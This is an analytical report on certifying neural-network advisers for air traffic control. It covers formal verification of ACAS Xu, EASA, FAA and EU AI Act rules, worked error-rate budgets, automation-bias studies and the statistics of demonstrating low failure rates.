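Each network has 300 internal units like the two-line example above. A unit is "on" and outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that decides a unit's state only when the proof depends on it, and so skips nearly all of these patterns.

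One property concerned an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching nearly head-on at high speed. The researchers proved for all 42 networks they checked that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score in that range. The proofs took about eight hours of computing in total, and they cover every point in the range, whereas a million tests could have missed a single bad one. For another property, about when a network may change an earlier "weak left" recommendation, the method found an input that broke the rule, which is just as useful to a developer.

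That was the state of the art in 2017. Researchers have since held yearly competitions in which ACAS Xu is a standard benchmark, and the leading tools now answer nearly all of its questions within the limit of about two minutes each. Some competition networks have more than 100 million weights, but the properties proved for these are usually narrow, for example that small changes to the pixels of one photograph can't change its label. Paterson and colleagues still consider these methods unable to handle many networks that industry uses, and warn that a disturbance that is convenient mathematically may not match anything that happens in the world.

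Even a complete proof covers only the property someone wrote down. The head-on property concerns one decision at one moment, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters. The earlier proofs were correct, but they still found encounters that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder flying straight.

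ACAS Xu is also easier to check than most advisers. Its networks imitate a table, so a developer can calculate the intended answer for any input. An adviser trained on controllers' decisions has no such table. Its developer can still try to prove that it obeys firm limits, such as never suggesting an occupied flight level, but cannot prove that its advice is good.

### Where an adviser falls on EASA's scale

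EASA describes four levels of AI. At Level 0, software gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it supports a person's analysis or decisions. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it runs with little or no real-time human intervention.

An adviser is at EASA's Level 1B, the upper half of Level 1, because it helps someone choose an action. If the invented adviser instead sent its instructions to the cockpit by data link unless the controller cancelled them within ten seconds, the system would move up to Level 2, even though the model and most of the screen would be the same.

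At Level 1, the controller needs an explanation that fits the time available. The controller can check "Turn right 20 degrees to pass seven miles behind the crossing aircraft" against the radar picture. A chart of which inputs influenced the network may help the developer find a fault, but a controller with twenty seconds to decide can't use it. EASA treats the controller's and developer's needs separately, and also expects the system to record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

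EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept learned components only below the two highest assurance levels, A and B, and only if developers trained them offline on examples with known answers.

The FAA has started even lower, at level D, working with Collins Aerospace on a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The two agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. This is a useful precedent because the network is a learned adviser. However, bad advice about cruising altitude mostly wastes fuel, and the network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so, as with ACAS Xu, the developers had something to compare it with.

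### The rules so far

EASA's 2024 guidance isn't binding. In November 2025 the agency published a "notice of proposed amendment", NPA 2025-07, which would turn much of the guidance into detailed specifications. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period and quoted EASA as wanting to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

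In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejects "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track. Taken literally, that would exclude most neural networks from the uses the association has in mind. EASA is less strict in its guidance, where it expects additional safety measures if nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic. That seems reasonable for an adviser if the measures work without the model, as a conventional conflict alert does. The association has a stronger case when it argues that calling something AI is no reason to accept less control over it.

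The first proposal is generic. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that a second, planned for 2026, would apply it to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's list of recent AI work for a September 2026 conference included the first proposal but not the second. It also included a new draft of the guidance, which EASA (2026) says adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Comments on that draft closed in August.

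#### The industry standard

Companies are also waiting for a joint standard from two industry bodies, SAE International in the US (as ARP6983) and EUROCAE in Europe (as ED-324). It would cover learned components in aircraft and air traffic systems, roughly as DO-178C covers ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while the committee worked through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. Supporting material and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

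The first edition covers only models that were trained on examples with known answers and stay fixed in service. It also goes no higher than DO-178C level C, or AL3 for air traffic systems, which corresponds to "major" failures. If assessors rated missing or incorrect advice from a control-room adviser as "hazardous", as the FAA does for TCAS, the developer couldn't use the standard as written.

One way around this is to add conventional software that checks each suggestion and blocks any that would bring two aircraft too close. Agogino and colleagues describe NASA tools for building such monitors. If the monitor is independent, a fault in the learned part can do less harm, which may justify a lower level for that part. But blocking bad suggestions doesn't help when the adviser misses a conflict, so the monitor would also have to look for conflicts itself.

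#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply both before and after release. Providers must manage risks, use relevant and representative data, prepare technical documentation and build in logging. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products.

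The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. These requirements will therefore reach an AI air traffic adviser through the aviation rules that EASA is drafting, and the timing depends more on EASA's second proposal than on either date in the Act.

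The 2026 regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system now counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. One intended solely for user assistance or efficiency doesn't count. This sensibly excludes tools such as rota software, but it also gives suppliers a reason to describe a conflict adviser as an efficiency tool. Controllers will act on the adviser's suggestions in the same way however it is described, so regulators should look at how people will use it.

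### How much evidence is enough?

These frameworks list many tasks but give very few figures that a developer could use to decide when to stop. Agogino and colleagues set out the evidence that NASA researchers consider necessary, but say they didn't address how much of it is sufficient. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise safety measures and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds.

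Luettig and colleagues followed EASA's development steps for their lighting system and met key objectives, although many others didn't apply because EASA had written them for systems with a human user. They then tried the Overarching Properties, an approach the FAA supports. It requires an argument that the intended behaviour is right, that the system matches it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. This exposed several reasons to doubt the learned part. A team can evidently complete much of the prescribed work and still have gaps in its argument.

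EASA's answer is to ask that systems have "evidence proportionate to their safety and operational impact", with more effort where the risk is greater or people rely more heavily on the system. Both agencies also argue for starting with less critical uses and tightening the guidance as they gain experience. A universal threshold would make little sense, because a cruising-altitude adviser and a conflict adviser shouldn't have to meet the same one. The objection also applies to conventional software, since nobody has shown that DO-178C's objectives are enough.

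This is a good defence of caution, but it only partly answers the question. Under proportionality, a conflict adviser needs more evidence than a cruising-altitude adviser, but the principle doesn't specify whether that means ten times as many test cases or ten thousand times as many. The comparison with DO-178C also makes the new frameworks look better than they are. Software developed under that older standard has rarely caused accidents in decades of service, while learned components have no such record in aviation.

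The FAA comes closer to asking for numbers. It is concerned that the draft industry standard concentrates on the development process, and it wants evidence about the model as deployed. For each system, it expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence in that figure and sensitivity to small input changes, and then show that the system meets them. The applicant still proposes the figures, and the FAA decides whether they are strict enough. The agency and the company generally keep the records of these agreements between themselves, so the next developer may have to negotiate from scratch.

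## How often may an adviser be wrong?

An applicant who has to propose an error rate can work backwards from harm. The operator decides how often it could tolerate a particular accident or near-accident. Engineers then estimate how often the safeguards between the adviser and that harm would fail to stop a mistake. Together, these two figures give the maximum error rate for the adviser.

Engineers often do this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harm and branches down into the failures that could combine to cause it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use fault trees to turn a safety limit for an underwater robot into a limit for the learned component that recognises objects. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, works in the opposite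 direction, from cause to harm. A gap in the training data leaves a weakness in the model, an unusual input exposes it, and the wrong output becomes dangerous if nothing afterwards compensates for it. When the model is an adviser, the person receiving the advice is the first who might compensate for the error.

For the invented en-route adviser, the calculation is:

harm per hour = suggestions per hour × chance that a suggestion is a hazardous error × chance that the controller accepts it × chance that later protections fail

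Let the harm be a serious loss of separation, in which two aircraft come much closer than the rules allow. The later protections are the conventional conflict alert and the planning controller in the next seat. Suppose the operator tolerates 0.00001 of these events per hour, or one in 100,000 hours, and the later protections fail 1% of the time. At 20 suggestions an hour:

0.00001 = 20 × error chance × acceptance × 0.01

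The error chance multiplied by the acceptance can therefore be at most 0.00005, which is 1 in 20,000.

| Hazardous errors that the controller accepts | Permitted chance of a hazardous error | Hazardous errors a year in this sector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 2,000 | 36 or 37 |
| 30% | 1 in 6,000 | About 12 |
| 100% | 1 in 20,000 | 3 or 4 |

Every row gives the same rate of harm, one serious loss of separation in about 27 years. An assumption about the controller can therefore relax the software requirement tenfold. If all 32 of the London centre's sectors used such an adviser for ten hours a day, the same hourly rate would mean slightly more than one event a year. An operator should therefore set the limit for its whole service before dividing it among sectors.

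### When the safeguards fail together

Engineers usually put overall averages into this formula. That is correct only if the factors are independent, meaning that controllers and later protections do no worse on the adviser's actual errors than they do on average. In a control room, the same difficult conditions can make the adviser, the controllers and the later protections all perform worse at once.

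Suppose 10% of suggestions come during thunderstorms. Controllers accept 5% of hazardous errors in good weather but 55% in storms, when they are busy. The later protections fail 0.5% of the time in good weather and 5.5% in storms, because the planning controller is busy too. Testers who planted errors evenly across all suggestions would correctly report that controllers accept 10% of hazardous errors on average and that the later protections fail 1% of the time. The formula would then give a limit of one hazardous error in 2,000 suggestions.

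Storms are hard for the adviser as well, so suppose 80% of its errors happen in them. The chance that a hazardous error gets past everyone is then:

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.055 = 0.024

Multiplying the averages gave 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Harm would be 24 times as frequent as the operator intended, or nearly once a year in this one sector. To meet the original target, the adviser could make at most one hazardous error in about 48,500 suggestions. That limit is stricter than the one for a controller who accepts every suggestion, because the later protections also fail more often when they are needed.

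Shared data can cause the same problem in any weather. If an aircraft transmits the wrong height, the adviser, the controller's display and the conflict alert may all use it. Suppose 1 in 20 hazardous errors came from faults like this, which no safeguard could detect. Those errors alone would cause harm 50 times as often as the averages predict.

Errors can also cluster. Dong and colleagues' measure of reliability assumes that successive inputs are independent, but consecutive radar updates are nearly identical, and a model that gets one wrong will probably get the next wrong too. Burton therefore suggests that developers may need to limit the number of consecutive errors as well as the average error rate.

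### Wrong, missing and late advice, and false alarms

A single error rate also doesn't show which mistakes are easier for people to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, which involve wrong advice, and errors of omission, which involve missing advice.

Wrong advice at least gives the controller something to check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of an air traffic tool that solves one conflict but creates another. To catch the second conflict, the controller has to look beyond the two aircraft the suggestion is about.

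Missing advice is harder to catch than wrong advice, because it gives controllers nothing to check. Suppose they accept 10% of wrong suggestions but overlook 50% of the conflicts that the adviser misses. For simplicity, assume also that each kind of error has 20 opportunities an hour to occur and accounts for half of the tolerable harm. The adviser can then give hazardous advice at most once in 4,000 opportunities, but can miss a needed suggestion at most once in 20,000.

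Correct advice can arrive too late to use. If a suggestion appears when two airliners approaching head-on are 10 miles apart, they will break the 5-mile minimum in 20 seconds. In that time the controller has to read the suggestion, judge it and speak, and the pilot has to respond before the aircraft starts to turn. Testers can set a deadline, such as three minutes before the loss of separation, and count any later suggestion as missing.

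A false alarm is a suggestion to solve a conflict that doesn't exist. It is hazardous only if the unnecessary manoeuvre creates a real conflict, but frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the tool. In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, one controller recalled a tool that flagged possible conflicts, at least half of which were not real. Controllers had to get good at filtering out the false ones.

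The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the consequences of each. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lift doors with Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Lift doors that reopen needlessly are a small nuisance, so designers can tolerate many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone. Pilots would not have trusted Auto GCAS if it had often interrupted their flying unnecessarily.

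Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often an adviser may be wrong. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) studied Conflict Probe, a function of the FAA's en-route system that predicts losses of separation up to 20 minutes ahead. They combined 12 earlier experiments and estimated that an automated aid starts to improve people's performance when it is right about 65% of the time, although the data were compatible with anything from 39% to 72%. Conflict Probe met this threshold when the researchers counted every harmless pair of aircraft it ignored as a correct prediction, but not when they counted none.

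An invented day of traffic shows why. Out of 1,000 pairs of aircraft, 10 are in conflict. The tool flags 8 of these, misses 2 and raises 8 false alarms. It classifies 990 pairs correctly, or 99%. If the 982 pairs it correctly left unflagged don't count, it is right in 8 cases out of 18, or 44%. Half of its alerts are false, and it misses a fifth of the real conflicts. The 65% estimate also concerns average performance, so a tool accurate enough to help controllers on most days can still cause too many rare, serious events.

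### Three standards of acceptable risk

The calculation so far takes the tolerable rate as given. Regulators have several ways of choosing that rate, but Dong and colleagues found no commonly accepted practice for choosing it for systems with learned components.

#### An absolute limit

A regulator can set one maximum rate of harm for everybody, as the FAA does for aircraft systems in each severity class. Developers then know the target before they start, and passengers get the same protection wherever they fly. One way to choose this maximum, called minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the natural death rate of the group least likely to die and requires that a new system not add significantly to it.

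The main objection to a strict limit is that it can exclude a system that would improve safety. If controllers working alone cause two serious losses of separation in 100,000 hours, a regulator that insists on one would reject a system that reduces the number to 1.5. A precise limit can also give the impression that failure rates can be measured precisely. Burton points out that nobody can fully know how often each kind of input occurs in a complex operation, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

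#### No worse than current practice

French law requires new railway systems to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and US regulators require new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Dong and colleagues consider comparison with average human performance a promising approach for many learned systems. This approach is appealing because the public already lives with the present risk, and a regulator would have no reason to refuse something safer.

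The comparison has to cover the whole operation, with and without the adviser. Suppose controllers alone cause two serious losses of separation in 100,000 hours, and the adviser's own errors add one, the most it is permitted. If the adviser also prevents 60% of the existing losses, the total falls to 1.8, but if it prevents only 40%, the total rises to 2.2. In the second case, the adviser makes the sector more dangerous even though it meets its absolute limit.

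This standard can also preserve bad practice, and it depends on a human baseline that is hard to measure. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report that 13 Norwegian doctors, before they had any help from AI, found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 11.6% to 46.2% of examinations, depending on the doctor. Some of this variation comes from differences between patients, since doctors found far fewer polyps in people with inflammatory bowel disease. An adviser that matched the average of about 30% would therefore be better than some of these doctors and worse than others, and it would be hard to tell which ones.

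Human error rates are even harder to measure in air traffic control, because serious losses of separation are rare and a single sector may go years without one. Records also tend to leave out mistakes that a colleague caught in time, and an operator would need those to compare a controller's error rate with an adviser's.

#### As low as reasonably practicable

This principle, known as ALARP, comes from British law. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost and effort of going further would be out of proportion to the benefit. If six more months of training on storm data would halve an adviser's errors, the developer can't refuse just because the adviser already meets its target. This makes the principle especially useful for software that developers can retrain.

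But people can honestly disagree about what is practicable, and the party that knows the most about the costs is the one that would have to pay them. On its own, the principle could also excuse a dangerous system whose flaws are expensive to fix.

The standards work better together. An absolute limit protects people from a system whose risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits. A comparison with current practice shows whether the adviser helps, and ALARP gives the developer a reason to keep reducing risk after the adviser has passed both. For the invented sector, the comparison would probably be the hardest to make, because it requires years of consistent records from before the adviser was introduced.

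### Do people catch the errors?

Whichever standard applies, the permitted error rate depends on how often controllers accept bad advice. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports a simulator study of experienced controllers using a conflict-detection aid. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their workload. When the aid was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it. An adviser can therefore weaken the human check that the safety calculation relies on.

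The best results for human review come from a hospital simulation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 intensive-care doctors choose drug doses for six simulated patients each, before and after seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those they referred to a senior colleague. With these results, the formula would permit a hazardous error rate of between 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 1,600.

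The conditions were favourable for catching unsafe doses, though. Those doses were extreme, and the doctors had no need to hurry and had each already settled on a dose. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet tested the tool on patients in real time. Even so, the doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

Doctors did worse in a trial with subtler work, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Researchers in Pakistan randomly divided 44 doctors into two groups. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which for one group contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group named the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group,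 an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. If the errors did not affect the three cases with sound recommendations, the drop in accuracy in the other three was about twice that difference.

Experience reduces the errors that wrong AI advice causes but doesn't eliminate them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. They were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, their accuracy dropped to between 20% and 46%, with the most experienced group at the upper end. The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study in which incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points.

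Kahn and colleagues found that people accepted wrong advice less often in a task outside medicine. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them an AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These are shares of all trials, and about half of the advice was correct, so people followed a higher share of the wrong advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

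#### What changes the acceptance rate

These results differ too much for a single acceptance rate to apply to all advisers. The size of the error matters, and so does the effort of correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Similarly, a controller can accept a suggested heading by reading it out, but has to work out a new plan to replace it.

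The rarity of errors may matter even more, because it's hard to stay suspicious of an adviser that is almost always right. In the two experiments with doctors that planted errors at a stated rate, a third or a half of the advice was wrong. An adviser that makes 20 suggestions an hour, with one hazardous error in every 2,000, makes one such error every 100 hours. A controller who uses it for four hours a shift would see one about every 25 shifts. At one error in 20,000, the controller would see one about every 250 shifts, or roughly once a working year.

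A review that Kahn and colleagues cite supports this concern. It found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A developer could therefore reduce hazardous errors from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 6,000, but if controllers became more trusting and accepted 30% of them instead of 10%, the rate of accepted hazardous errors would stay at 1 in 20,000. This is a reason to measure acceptance again after each improvement, but it doesn't justify leaving errors in to keep people alert.

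Better design can help people check an AI adviser's recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with AI recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. Some of the doctors also saw the AI's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other AI models, so part of the benefit came from a second automatic check. In a control room, that check would need to be independent of the adviser's data and training, or both could make the same mistake.

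### Are people and AI better together?

Humans do more than catch errors, so researchers have also compared the whole team with each member working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

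People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was stronger. The team beat both, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one of the experiments, the AI identified 73% of birds correctly and people 81%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help users decide, made no significant difference on average across the experiments.

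Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, teams fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but dividing the work may not be the cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

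These findings are encouraging for the "no worse than current practice" standard, since people usually improve when they get an AI adviser. Average performance is the wrong measure for deciding whether a very good adviser should act alone, however, even though the findings seem to support it. Suppose an adviser makes 10,000 suggestions, of which five are hazardous, and a reviewer behaves like the doctors in the intensive-care simulation. The reviewer stops four of the hazardous suggestions and about 2,900 good ones. If the replacements for those 2,900 are slightly worse, the reviewer lowers the average quality of the decisions. Preventing four disasters could easily be worth that in a hospital or a control room, as long as the reviewer made sure that none of the 2,900 replacements was itself hazardous.

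### Does the human check weaken over time?

A controller who has stopped looking for conflicts may gradually become worse at finding them. The adviser's failure to give advice would then do more harm, and switching the adviser off would be more dangerous.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI detection in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the later period.

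The study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused the decline. The two groups of patients also differed in sex and use of sedation, and Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that change could have been due to chance.

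Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and found no loss of skill. The less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The first and last figures did not differ significantly after adjustment. For experienced doctors the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Their odds ratio for after versus before was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, but not a smaller one.

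Learning with AI may even improve doctors' skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI detection later performed better on their own, though the study included only six doctors. Together, the colonoscopy studies show that skill loss is a plausible but unproven risk that operators should monitor.

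Even a modest loss in detection could change the calculation substantially. Suppose controllers notice 90% of the conflicts that the adviser misses. If their detection fell by the same proportion as in the Polish study, they would notice 71%. The share they overlook would rise from 10% to 29%, so the adviser's permitted rate of missed conflicts would have to fall by almost two-thirds.

For the invented adviser, 1 in 20,000 is a better starting target than 1 in 2,000. Under the FAA's guidance on crew errors, an assessment can count on people to respond to a warning they will recognise, but a wrong suggestion comes with no warning and looks just like a right one. The stricter target therefore assumes that controllers catch no errors. This is harsh, since they will certainly catch some, and a target ten times stricter could delay a useful tool. An operator that wants to count on its controllers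 to catch errors can measure how often they accept plausible wrong suggestions in its own control room, under realistic workloads. But at one error every 100 hours, most test sessions would contain none, so testers would have to plant errors far more often than the adviser makes them. Controllers who keep finding errors are likely to check more carefully than they would in service.

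## How many trials does it take to show a low failure rate?

An operator that limits its adviser to one hazardous error in 20,000 suggestions can check this limit by running the adviser many times and counting the errors. If it makes 60,000 suggestions without a hazardous error, the operator can be 95% confident that it meets the limit. This assumes that the trials resemble real use and that somebody would have noticed an error, and both conditions are harder to meet than the required number of trials.

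### What a failure rate means for software

Butler and Finelli accept in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out, so in one sense a program is simply correct or incorrect. But its inputs from the outside world arrive in an unpredictable order, so its errors also occur at unpredictable times.

Suppose the en-route adviser always gives dangerous advice when two climbing aircraft cross in a strong tailwind, and never otherwise. If 1 suggestion in 5,000 concerns such a pair, the failure rate is 1 in 5,000. In a sector where these pairs are ten times as common, the same software has a failure rate of 1 in 500. A failure rate therefore belongs to the software and its operational profile together, the profile being how often each kind of situation occurs in real use:

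failure rate = sum, over all situations, of (share of suggestions made in that situation × chance of a hazardous error in it)

In the earlier thunderstorm example, storms account for 10% of suggestions and 80% of errors. With that split, an adviser that just meets the limit of 1 in 20,000 errs once in 2,500 suggestions during storms and once in 90,000 the rest of the time. If storms account for 30% of suggestions one summer, its overall failure rate rises to about 1 in 7,800, even though the software hasn't changed.

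Dong and colleagues turn this sum into a reliability model for learned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They estimate how likely each region of possible inputs is in real use, and how often small changes to an input within that region make the classifier get it wrong. Weighting the second estimate by the first gives the chance of a misclassification on a random input. They believe their model was the first to use both kinds of evidence, since earlier robustness tests treated rare and common inputs alike. An air traffic adviser would be harder to assess this way, because a conflict may have several acceptable solutions rather than one correct label.

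Engineers disagree about whether it makes sense to assign software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that applying the statistics of hardware wear to software gives overly optimistic results. Aviation's DO-178C standard reflects a similar view, while IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing of software.

The same disagreement extends to learned components. In a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) reported that the committee drafting the joint aviation standard for machine learning was arguing about whether a learned model has a failure rate. Pai read EASA's guidance as saying that it does, and thought this contradicted the agency's position on ordinary software. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning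 components*, believe that learned components can realistically meet only requirements that state an explicit probability of failure, and that existing functional safety standards rule out such requirements. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still considers it an open question how to verify such components for safety-critical use.

The case for measuring a failure rate is stronger for a learned component than for ordinary software. Someone who refuses to assign a failure rate to a hand-written program can still trace its requirements and review its code. Those checks show very little about a neural network, so without a measured rate there is little evidence to judge it by.

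### What an error-free run can show

Suppose each suggestion has the same probability *p* of being a hazardous error, regardless of what happened before. The chance of getting through *n* suggestions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the results. By convention, "reasonably" often means that a run this good would have at least a 5% chance of happening, so the bound is the value of *p* that solves:

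(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3/n

One error doesn't have to end the test, but it makes the test longer. The tester now needs the chance of zero errors or one error to be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.74/n

With two errors the bound is about 6.30/*n*. For the invented adviser, which makes 200 suggestions a day, the numbers are:

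| Limit to demonstrate | Suggestions with no error | Days in one sector | Suggestions with one error | Days in one sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 30 | 9,500 | 47 |
| 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 | 90 | 28,500 | 142 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 300 | 95,000 | 474 |

95% confidence means that an adviser worse than the limit would pass the test less than one time in 20. It does not mean, as people often assume, that there is a 95% probability that the adviser meets its limit. Good advisers can also fail the test. If the limit is 1 in 2,000 and the true rate is 1 in 4,000, the adviser has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 6,000 suggestions. Even at a true rate of 1 in 20,000, ten times better than required, it would fail about a quarter of the time. A developer whose adviser only just meets the limit should expect to fail, or plan a much longer test that allows for several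 errors.

Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508 that is based on the same arithmetic. At 95% confidence, a function that is rarely needed must respond correctly to 300 demands in a row for the lowest safety integrity level and 300,000 for the highest. A function in continuous use must run without failure for 3 million to 3 billion hours, depending on the level.

An operator could also count the harm itself instead of bad suggestions. To show that serious losses of separation happen less than once in 100,000 hours, it would need about 300,000 hours without one, or 82 years in a sector that uses the adviser for ten hours a day. A limit of one in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous use. The advantage of counting harm is that it needs no assumptions about how many errors the controllers and the conflict alert will stop. But the public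 would be exposed to the risk throughout, whereas testers can count bad suggestions in shadow running, before any reach an aircraft.

### Why testing can't reach the strictest targets

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should conclude after it has run for a time *t₀* without failing. Their answer for the chance that it survives a further time *t* is:

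t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. By the same reasoning, an adviser that has made 60,000 suggestions without an error has only an even chance of making the next 60,000 without one.

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one copy to fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years, but the systems are so expensive that test programmes can rarely afford more than ten.

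Developers can fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the gains shrink over time. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and matters less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment with six small programs and found that, even if every repair worked, discovering the last relevant fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

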